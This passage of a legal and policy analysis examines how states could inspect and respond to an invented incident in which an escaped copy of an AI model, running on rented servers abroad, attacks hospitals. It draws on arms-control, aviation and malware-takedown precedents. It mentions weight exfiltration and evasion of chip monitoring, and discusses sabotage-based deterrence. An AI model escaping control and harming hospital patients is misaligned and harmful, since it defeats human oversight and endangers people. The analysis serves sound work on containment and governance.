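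Requesting a waiver would also help State C find out why it is being refused. If State A's minister has the power to release the indicators but declines, the refusal is a political choice, whatever law the minister cites. If officials agree to help but cannot work out who should sign, the obstacle is a missing procedure. None of these laws is known to have delayed OpenAI's warnings to Australia, so a waiver would have made no difference there.

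The executive cannot remove some of these obstacles on its own. The developer owns its trade secrets and may refuse to release them even if State A's ministers ask. The European Commission cannot suspend data protection rights even briefly, because courts enforce them against the Commission too. An American president who wants companies to share information freely needs Congress to renew their protection from lawsuits.

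## Could outsiders inspect the site of an AI incident?

State C's investigators may not enter a data centre in State B unless State B agrees, and a government under suspicion has good reasons to say no. A treaty can reduce this problem if states consent to inspections before anyone suspects them. A state that later refuses entry then breaks a promise. The agreements on nuclear material and chemical weapons contain such a promise. The nuclear notification treaty does not, and neither do the health regulations, so the WHO had to negotiate each of its missions to China. The rules on air accidents instead give foreign investigators a part in an inquiry that the host country runs.

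### North Korea's refusal

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons let the IAEA check that they are not using nuclear material to make weapons. Most inspections are routine visits to sites that the state has declared. If the state's information is inadequate, the IAEA can also ask for a special inspection, which may include undeclared sites.

North Korea's inspection agreement took effect in April 1992. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea said it had extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, which should have matched if both came from a single operation. They didn't match, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it admitted, perhaps grams or kilograms more.

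The IAEA believed two other sites held nuclear waste that could help settle the question. North Korea refused access because the sites were military and because the agency had used information from a third party (American satellite photographs). Hans Blix, the agency's director general, formally requested access on 9 February 1993. On 25 February the agency's board declared access essential and urgent, which under the agreement meant that North Korea could not delay by disputing the request. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT to defend its "supreme interests". The board found North Korea in breach on 1 April, 51 days after the request, and reported the case to the UN Security Council. The following January a British minister told parliament that North Korea was still refusing access, according to Hansard (1994).

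North Korea could not legally justify its refusal by citing sovereignty, because it had already consented to special inspections and, as Blix told the North Koreans, calling a site military did not exempt the site. But the IAEA cannot force its way in. Its 1992 special inspection in Romania took place at the new government's invitation. Refusing has worse consequences for a state that has consented in advance, but the state can still refuse.

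The samples are a useful precedent for AI, because they showed that North Korea's account was wrong before anyone searched the disputed sites. Investigators could likewise compare the records that the developer, the cloud company and the hospitals kept of the same attack. An event missing from one set would show that somebody's account was incomplete.

### Inspection on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, allows a party that suspects a breach to demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the other party must let the inspectors in.

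The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of all its members decide, within 12 hours, that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and an accused state can't do it with the support of only a few allies. Trapp (2019) notes in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that this threshold is higher than the two-thirds majority the Council needs for other matters of substance.

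The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, an annex, sets out the timetable. Suppose an AI treaty copied that timetable and State C demanded an inspection at hour 20, when it traced the hostile traffic to State B. The table assumes that State B hears of the demand at once and that inspectors are ready to leave.

| Step | Limit in the chemical treaty | Hour in the invented case |
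|---|---|---|
| The Council can no longer stop the inspection | 12 hours after it receives the request | 32 |
| Inspectors land in State B | At least 12 hours after State B hears of the request | 32 at the earliest |
| State B starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the inspectors land | 44 |
| Inspectors reach the edge of the site | 36 hours after they land | 68 |
| Inspectors get inside | 108 hours after they land | 140 |

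State C's hospitals begin turning emergency patients away at hour 48, but the inspectors would not get inside the site until hour 140. Much of that delay is time allowed for the two sides to argue about the site's boundary. If the host has already declared the site, inspectors can reach it within 24 hours of landing and get inside within another three, by hour 59. An agreed register of large data centres would therefore save more than three days.

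Rules on "managed access" let the host limit what inspectors see once they are inside. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to checking for banned substances or their breakdown products. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspicion. The inspectors cannot come from the accusing or the accused state, though the accuser may send an observer if the host agrees.

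These rules would need changes for AI, because most of the evidence would be on computers that a host may cover or log off. The limited chemical test would adapt well, with inspectors learning only whether a sample of traffic matched the developer's records. The rules on leaving the site would work poorly, since they let inspectors check goods vehicles but not people or their private cars. Someone could carry a model's weights out in a pocket, or send them over the network without leaving the building.

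### Why has nobody demanded one?

As of July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In March 2026 France took the milder step of making a joint request for clarification, as OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records. The state that receives such a request has ten days to answer.

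States have suspected violations without demanding an inspection. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses why Washington had not demanded an inspection if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them, a question raised by the arms control expert Paul Walker. An accuser may fear that a demand would reveal its intelligence sources, or that inspectors would find nothing and seem to clear a guilty state. It may also expect a demand in return. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) adds that formal procedures are very public, and that states can misuse the publicity.

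Some obstacles are clerical. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. Waiting for a visa can hold up inspectors even when they have the right to go anywhere without delay.

States accept inspections that carry no accusation. UNODA reports that the OPCW carried out 200 inspections of the chemical industry in 2024 and marked its 500th in China. States also invite inspectors to their own territory. After a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to test samples there. Its experts confirmed which nerve agent it was but did not say who had used it. State C could likewise invite neutral experts to examine its hospitals' logs, without anyone else's consent.

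### When the host leads

Air accident investigations begin from an event that everyone accepts has happened. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes must open and run an investigation, but it may hand all or part of it to another country, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. In 2014, after a missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over its territory, Ukraine let the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens, lead the investigation.

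The host country must notify certain other countries of a crash, such as the one where the aircraft was made. Each of them can appoint a representative with advisers, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. They must send the host any relevant information as soon as possible after they hear of the crash. Their representatives can work from their home countries, according to ICAO's *Participation of States in investigations*. They may also comment formally on the investigation, according to AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator. The host should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and publish the final one within 12 months, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by IFALPA, the international pilots' federation.

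The system partly works between rivals. When a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators travelled there and later helped recover data from a flight recorder at a laboratory in Washington. But three years later China had not published a final report. The rules are weakest when the host is at fault. In January 2020 Iran's military shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, and Iran, as the host, led the investigation. It denied responsibility for three days and waited until July to have the flight recorders read in Paris.

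For AI, the drafters would have to decide where an incident occurs. If it occurs where the harm falls, State C would lead the investigation, and States A and B would owe it information from the start. This suits the invented case well because State C has the strongest motive to find out what happened, but State C would still have no power over the servers in State B.

### Why biological weapons have no inspectorate

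The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system. A state that suspects another of a breach can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme for almost two decades.

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations of suspected sites. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not catch cheats, since a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons. He also said it would expose American work on biological defence and the trade secrets of drug and biotechnology companies, and could weaken export controls.

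Inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive, because honest laboratories would admit inspectors and lose secrets, while a cheat would work somewhere else. The United States also had projects to hide. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory and a model of a Soviet biological bomb, which the agencies said were for defensive research. The main American objections were that inspections would be ineffective and would expose secrets, and these would have applied even without a norm of non-interference.

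Inspecting AI is more like inspecting biology than chemistry, because the same chips can run a harmless model or a dangerous one, and a small team can hide a copy. However, investigators of an AI incident start with a specific event, a date and often a known set of servers. Their work is therefore much easier than searching a whole country for a secret programme.

### What would an AI investigator need to see?

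Much of the evidence could travel to the investigators, so they would need to enter the site for only part of their work.

| Evidence | What it could show | Could outsiders check it from abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital logs and hostile traffic | What the system did, when, and from which addresses | Yes, if State C shares them |
| The cloud company's computing records | Who rented the machines, how long they ran and what else they contacted | Mostly, if the company sends copies |
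| The developer's logs | How the copy got out and what task it had | Partly, because the developer could leave something out |
| The model | Whether it behaves as the runaway copy did, and what else it can do | Yes, through a supervised connection |
| The machines themselves | Whether the copy has stopped and whether another remains there | Hardly |
| Staff | What they knew and when | By video, if they can speak freely |

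Preserving these records is more urgent than reading them, because companies may routinely delete them. As soon as a request arrives, States A and B should order the companies to stop deleting records.

The companies could also protect their logs against later tampering without revealing them. Software can turn a file into a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character. The developer would send State C the hash within minutes and keep the file. If State C saw the file months later, it could compute the hash again and compare the two. A match would prove that nobody had changed the file since the developer made the hash, but not that the file was accurate or complete at that point.

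Supervised access to the model has a similar weakness, since the developer could connect State C's experts to a different model. The experts could test for this by giving the model the same tasks that the runaway copy had carried out in the hospitals. If it behaved much as the copy had, that would be good evidence, though not proof, that it was the same model. Searching for other copies is much harder from abroad, which is the best argument for sending inspectors to the site. Even there, they could rule out other copies only on the machines they had examined.

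### Inspections in a treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed inspection rules for AI are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The treaty would halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans until developers can build it safely. An Executive Council, initially with only the United States and China as members, would govern the agreement by consensus.

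Any party with credible information about forbidden AI work could request a challenge inspection. If the Council approved it, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches could catch data carried out by hand but not data sent over a network. Both the inspected and the requesting state would have to accept the inspectors, and no country would have to admit more than 20 inspections a year.

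These conditions give the United States and China a veto. The draft says it follows the chemical treaty, but it reverses that treaty's default. Under the treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 states object, and the accused state has no vote. Under the draft, an inspection goes ahead only if every Council member agrees, including the accused state if it is a member. China could lawfully block an inspection of a Chinese laboratory, and the United States could block an inspection of a laboratory in an allied country.

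Other countries would not have that veto. If State B were outside the Council, the United States and China together could require it to open the data centre, although State B could still delay the inspection by rejecting the proposed inspectors. The draft reduces this risk by having a technical body keep lists of inspectors approved in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces it further, because the OPCW's director-general picks the team from inspectors already approved.

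The veto on challenge inspections has a reasonable defence. Neither government is likely to join a treaty that lets its main rival send inspectors into a military laboratory at will, and the chemical treaty's stronger right has never led to an inspection. The veto would also matter less because the draft relies heavily on other methods. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve larger training runs in person, and both governments would receive everything the technical body learned.

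The veto matters most at undeclared sites, which are the sites challenge inspections are meant for. A better rule would let an inspection go ahead unless every Council member voted to stop it. The World Trade Organization adopts its panels' rulings this way, so a losing country cannot block a ruling alone. The limit of 20 a year would keep a rival from using inspections as harassment. Washington and Beijing would probably refuse such a rule today, but Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for their own version either.

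The draft would also miss many incidents, because it is designed to detect forbidden development. A model that escaped and attacked hospitals might do enormous harm without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence.

### Would rivals let each other in?

The best evidence that outsiders might be able to inspect the site of an AI incident comes from nuclear arms control. From 1988 to 2001, under a treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. A later treaty, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. The inspected sites were among the most secret in either country. Both governments accepted the visits because each gained the same access, and neither treated an inspection it had agreed to as interference.

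New START also shows that such access is fragile. The United States and Russia suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia refused to resume them in 2022 after its invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Those who doubt that inspections could work for AI point out that an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the product itself, whereas counting missiles does not teach an inspector how to build one. A data centre may also hold the files of thousands of customers, including armies and hospitals. Scher and colleagues expect some military and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring, and would allow different methods for sensitive sites. They also think chip owners could probably get round today's remote monitoring tools.

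This is a strong argument against letting foreign officials explore a laboratory freely, but a much weaker one against an inspection to check whether a particular model ran on particular machines and whether it has stopped. The draft treaty's rules for checking training runs show how to limit what inspectors learn. Inspectors would examine code and data under supervision, the system would record what they opened, and they could not take any storage device away.

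### What works within hours?

Of the three existing models, the aviation rules suit an emergency best because they require states to share information before any inspector travels. In the invented case, State C would open the investigation, State B would send the cloud company's records, and the developer's engineers in State A would join by video, all without waiting for a visa or a vote. Under the chemical timetable, inspectors would get inside by hour 59 at best. Under the superintelligence draft, they could enter by hour 44, but only if the Council approved the inspection as soon as State C asked.

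The aviation rules depend on honest hosts and partners, as the Iranian case shows. If State A or State B sent false or incomplete records, State C would need a stronger right to inspect that it could use within days, and the chemical treaty's rule is the best model. Inspectors arriving then could find only what the companies had kept, so the order to preserve records would have to go out in the first hour.

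## When could a state act against an AI system abroad without consent?

Suppose State B never answers the letter that State C sent at hour 20. The copy of the model is still running on the rented servers, and the hospitals are close to turning emergency patients away. State C's government wants the servers stopped, but it needs a stronger legal justification the more its action intrudes on State B.

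### Measures at home

State C can block traffic from the servers at its own border and disconnect the hospitals' systems without needing a legal excuse. But the copy may change addresses, or another copy may already be running inside State C. Vermeer, who compared ways of stopping a rogue AI, found that shutting down the whole internet would severely disrupt essential services and probably not fully work, because the network has many alternative routes.

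State C can also use retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling State B's diplomats or ending aid. Kurosaki calls these measures "often inadequate", and they would rarely change anything within a day.

### Can a company stop the system instead?

Sovereignty is not at issue when a cloud company suspends a customer's rental under its own contract, or when a developer switches off a model on its own machines, wherever the model's users are. Anthropic needed no foreign government's agreement to disable two models in June 2026, after the American export order. A cloud company can also usually stop one customer's program without affecting anyone else's.

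This power creates a risk for states that depend on the company. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a chief executive's decision can amount to a veto over a country's military operations. Disabling a model could also harm a hospital that relied on it.

A developer's off switch does not work on copies running on other people's machines. In the invented case, the developer in State A can stop every copy of the model except the one attacking the hospitals. Anyone who has downloaded an openly released model can keep running it, and so can anyone who has stolen a model. Stopping these copies depends on who controls the machines. A cloud company may still be able to help, but if the copies are on private computers or in a government's own data centre, State C again needs cooperation from the owner or State B.

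If the cloud company has an office in State C, a court there might have the power to order it to suspend the rental. State B might object that the order takes effect in its territory, as China objected to the EU's investigation of JD.com, but the order would be a much milder intrusion than entering the servers.

State C cannot avoid the law by hiring someone to break in. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), what a company does on a state's instructions counts as the state's own act. These articles, which are separate from the commission's articles on transboundary harm, set out when a state is responsible for a breach of international law and what can excuse it. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary international law.

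### What could State A add?

State A can order the developer to help the cloud company recognise the copy, and it can press State B to reply. But it has no more right than State C to access the servers. Even if the developer owns the model, that doesn't entitle it or its government to access a computer in another country.

State A also has to be careful about what it gives State C. Under Article 16, a state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act is responsible for its help if the act would also have been unlawful for the helper. State A's lawyers would therefore want to know State C's legal ground for disabling the copy remotely before the developer supplied a tool to do it. They would not have this worry about a description of the copy's traffic that State C used to protect its own networks.

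Article 54 leaves open whether State A could take countermeasures on State C's behalf. In 2019 Estonia said that states could do this for one another in response to cyber operations, and France rejected the idea the same year.

### Remote action with consent

Under Article 20, State B's consent makes an act lawful if the act stays within the limits of that consent. Silence is not consent unless governments have agreed in advance to treat it that way. Under a 2004 agreement on ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction, the United States could board a Liberian ship if Liberia did not answer a request within two hours. State B could similarly agree to let a neighbour pause an unauthorised AI system on a rented server after two hours of silence, but not search the server or delete anything.

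Police have already removed malicious software from computers in many countries at once. Emotet was a criminal network of infected computers that spread other malicious software. In January 2021 the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine jointly took over its servers. The German federal police then distributed a file that removed Emotet from infected computers around the world on 25 April. The American authorities stressed that foreign officers, not the FBI, had placed the file on a server overseas. They also said that the operation did not extend to the computer owners' information and that the file did not remove other malicious software.

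Eight countries agreed to the Emotet operation, but the infected computers were in many more. There is no public record that all the other governments consented, and none is known to have protested. The absence of known protests is weak evidence of a right to act without consent, because a government may welcome the removal of criminal software and still object to the next intrusion.

Removing PlugX, spyware that the Justice Department attributes to hackers paid by the Chinese government, depended much more on consent. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia gained control of an internet address that infected computers contacted. SoS-VO's *Researchers Sinkhole PlugX Malware Server With 2.5 Million Unique IPs* reports that these computers were in 170 countries, with Nigeria, India, China and Iran among the most affected.

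Sekoia could have made the infected computers delete the malware, but it left the decision to each country's authorities because of the legal implications, according to SecurityWeek's *Self Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*. Thirty-four countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 expressed interest in a clean-up, and ten took part. The Paris prosecutor's office and a French police unit supervised the work, and each country could choose which of its networks to include, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. German authorities only told victims they were infected, according to heise's *Botnet Plug-X*.

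A federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants, which covered only computers in the United States. The warrants took the place of the owners' consent, since most owners did not know their computers were infected. The FBI first checked that the deletion command did not affect a computer's legitimate functions or collect its contents. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks. The FBI then notified the owners through their internet providers.

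The PlugX clean-up carefully respected sovereignty, but it was slow and incomplete. Only ten of 170 countries took part, and the first American warrant came about 11 months after Sekoia gained control of the address. That delay was tolerable because the hackers no longer controlled the address, but a hospital under attack could not wait that long. Sekoia took only a week to build the portal that governments used, so most of the delay probably had other causes, such as deciding whether to take part and obtaining court orders. Governments could do both before an AI incident.

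### Countermeasures

On the view that entering the servers violates sovereignty, State C needs a legal excuse to do so without consent. One such excuse is a countermeasure, but a countermeasure must respond to another state's breach, so State C has to identify something that State B did wrong. The attack on the hospitals is not State B's act, because nobody in its government ordered or controlled it. The only possible breach is State B's failure to take reasonable steps after hour 20, and governments disagree about whether the duty to take such steps binds them in cyberspace. If State B tried to stop the servers and failed, it probably committed no breach, because due diligence does not require success.

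The commission's articles also require State C to first call on State B to meet its obligations, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, though it can skip the announcement and the offer if it must act urgently to preserve its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and must not involve force. As far as possible, it should also let State C resume its own obligations afterwards, which is one reason to pause the copy rather than erase the server, and pausing also preserves evidence.

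A countermeasure also has to be a way of inducing State B to comply. If State C itself stops the copy, it does what State B should have done without inducing State B to do anything. A lenient lawyer would accept this because the result is what State B owed, but a strict one would expect pressure on State B's government, which might take weeks. The commission also warns in its commentary that a state takes countermeasures at its own peril, so State C would itself be acting unlawfully if it were wrong about the breach.

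### The plea of necessity

Necessity fits an accident better because it can apply even if no one did anything wrong. Under Article 25, State C could break an obligation to State B if this were the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of State B or of the international community. State C also cannot invoke necessity if it contributed to the situation.

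The commission's commentary cites the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, in March 1967. Its oil threatened the coast. After other measures had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. Like the runaway copy, the tanker was dangerous without anyone intending harm, but it was at sea, whereas the servers are inside another country. A 1969 treaty lets coastal states act against such wrecks on the high seas, but no treaty gives a similar right over servers. Under the 1969 treaty, a coastal state must normally consult the ship's state first, and it owes compensation if it does more than is reasonably necessary.

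Cyber Law Toolkit's *Plea of necessity* collects statements from eight governments that accept the plea for cyber operations in principle.

| Government | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Netherlands (2019) | Electricity, water and banking are essential interests; the threatened damage must be imminent and objectively verifiable, but need not be physical |
| France (2019) | The response must remain peaceful, and using it is a political decision |
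| Germany (2021) | Protecting citizens from serious physical harm is always an essential interest; a state may act before it has established where an operation came from |
| Norway (2021) | A victim may, under certain conditions, disrupt an unlawful operation that uses a third country's infrastructure |
| Japan (2021) | The requirements of Article 25 apply |
| Switzerland (2021) | The narrow exceptions may also apply to cyber operations |
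| Sweden (2022) | The plea will rarely be available |
| Czech Republic (2024) | The evidence reasonably available at the time must clearly establish the danger |

The German and Dutch views would help State C, which does not know about the developer in State A, because both allow a state to act without knowing the precise origin of the danger. Norway's example matches the geography of the case, but it assumes that someone is carrying out an unlawful operation, and there may be nobody directing a runaway model. Seven of the eight governments are European, so the list is a poor guide to how State B would react if it were outside Europe.

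The hardest condition for State C to meet is that entering the servers must be the only way to protect the hospitals. The plea fails if blocking the traffic would work, or if the cloud company is willing to suspend the rental. According to the commission's commentary, it fails even if the lawful alternative is more expensive or less convenient. The International Court of Justice applied the conditions strictly in 1997, when Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning a dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. The court found that the environmental dangers were too uncertain, that Hungary had other ways to deal with them, and that it had helped bring about the situation.

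State C would have a weak case at hour 20, when it has only just written to State B. Its case would be strong by hour 48 if it had also failed to reach the cloud company and could not keep the traffic out. It would not have to wait for deaths, since the plea covers imminent harm. It would still have to limit its response. Pausing one rented server would hardly threaten an essential interest of State B, but disabling a data centre that also ran State B's emergency services could. Even if the plea succeeded, Article 27 leaves open whether State C would have to compensate other customers for their losses.

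Necessity is much less useful against a danger that has not yet appeared. As Kurosaki notes, it is hard to show that a hidden compromise poses a grave and imminent peril. If State C learned that someone in State B had a stolen model but had not used it, State C would probably have to wait, although the thief might make more copies in the meantime. If State A pleaded necessity, it would also face the objection that its own weak supervision may have contributed to the escape.

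### Force and the "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Countermeasures cannot justify bombing the data centre, and on the usual view neither can necessity. The UN Charter forbids force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is acting in self-defence, which Article 51 allows when an "armed attack" occurs. O'Meara (2025), in *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context*, finds widespread acceptance that the law on force applies to cyber activities in principle. Several governments accept that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its effects are as serious as those of bombs or missiles, so many deaths in State C's hospitals might meet that part of the test.

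State C would then have to justify using force in State B, which had attacked nobody. Some governments hold that a state may strike an armed group in another country if that country is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. The United States used this argument to justify its 2014 attacks on Islamic State in Syria. Supporters note that Article 51 does not say the attacker must be a state, and they argue that a victim should not have to accept attacks just because the host does nothing. Mexico and others have objected that the doctrine weakens the ban on force. A 2004 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice supports the critics, because it described self-defence as a response to an armed attack by a state.

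Even if the doctrine is valid, it fits a runaway model badly because it concerns groups that choose to attack. If serious effects abroad were enough to justify force, a neighbour could have claimed a right to bomb Chernobyl in 1986. A poor country could also count as "unable" to act, and so become a lawful target, because its only cyber office did not answer at night.

The answer would be different if State B's government had sent the model to attack the hospitals, because this would be an ordinary attack by a state. Under Article 11 of the commission's articles, a state can also become responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. State B might meet that test if it announced that it approved of the attack and would protect the servers, but failing to answer a letter would not be enough.

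| What State C might do | Legal ground | Main condition | Available in the invented case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the traffic and disconnect hospitals | None needed | None | Yes, at once |
| Ask the cloud company to suspend the rental | The company's own contract | The company must agree | Yes, from hour 20 |
| Ask State A to make the developer help | State A's authority over the developer | State A must know of its part | Probably from hour 30 |
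| Pause the copy remotely with permission | Consent | State B must agree, perhaps in advance | No, unless an earlier agreement covers silence |
| Pause it as a countermeasure | Response to a breach | State B must have broken a duty | Doubtful |
| Pause it out of necessity | Grave and imminent peril | Nothing milder would work | Probably by hour 48 |
| Attack the data centre | Self-defence | An armed attack | Almost certainly not |

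### Would threats of sabotage prevent incidents?

Some writers propose that states act before an incident happens. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, and that losing control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore disable a project to build superintelligence before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would not attempt one.

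*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests a regime of this kind may come about by default. It describes sabotage that begins with cyberattacks and could escalate to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. MAIM's supporters want governments to tell each other in advance what would provoke each stage of escalation. They also want data centres built far from cities, and enough openness for rivals to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

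AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses mainly on the risk of mistaken belief. For example, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. In a hypothetical case, intelligence agencies watch 100 large projects, one of which is a real bid for superintelligence. If they recognise a real bid 90% of the time and wrongly flag a harmless project 5% of the time, they would raise on average 0.9 correct alarms and about five false ones, so any single alarm would be right only about 15% of the time. A careful government would look for more evidence, but it might not wait for any if it believed a breakthrough was days away. Its rival, expecting an attack, might strike first.

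Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that threats to attack a rival's AI program are credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to emerge in many small, uneven steps, which would leave no obvious moment to attack.

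In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce them. They propose fully autonomous AI research by AI systems as the trigger, and argue that deterrence can work even when the line is somewhat vague. They are right that governments may consider sabotage whether or not anyone endorses it. But open threats may not make governments more careful, since such threats would give each side a reason to hide its data centres and distrust every inspection.

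Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage self-defence, arguing that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war. Present law does not support this. Building a powerful model is not an armed attack, and no general rule forbids it, so a rival could not justify sabotage as a countermeasure, which requires a prior breach. A state that was racing to build superintelligence itself would also struggle to plead necessity, because it would have contributed to the danger. If a treaty banned such projects, other parties could respond to a breach with countermeasures, but still not with force. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger. That is possible, but a state that acted before the norms changed would be breaking the law.

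Threats of sabotage could also discourage governments from reporting incidents. If State A admitted that a developer had lost control of a very capable model, a rival might treat this as grounds for attacking that developer's data centres. State A would have a strong reason to keep quiet in the hours when a warning would be most useful.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China both promise not to attack each other's AI projects and invest in making their societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. A promise not to attack would be more useful for incidents if it expressly protected a state that had reported a loss of control and was trying to contain it. Rivals might not fully believe the promise, but it would at least remove one official reason for using an honest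 warning to choose targets.
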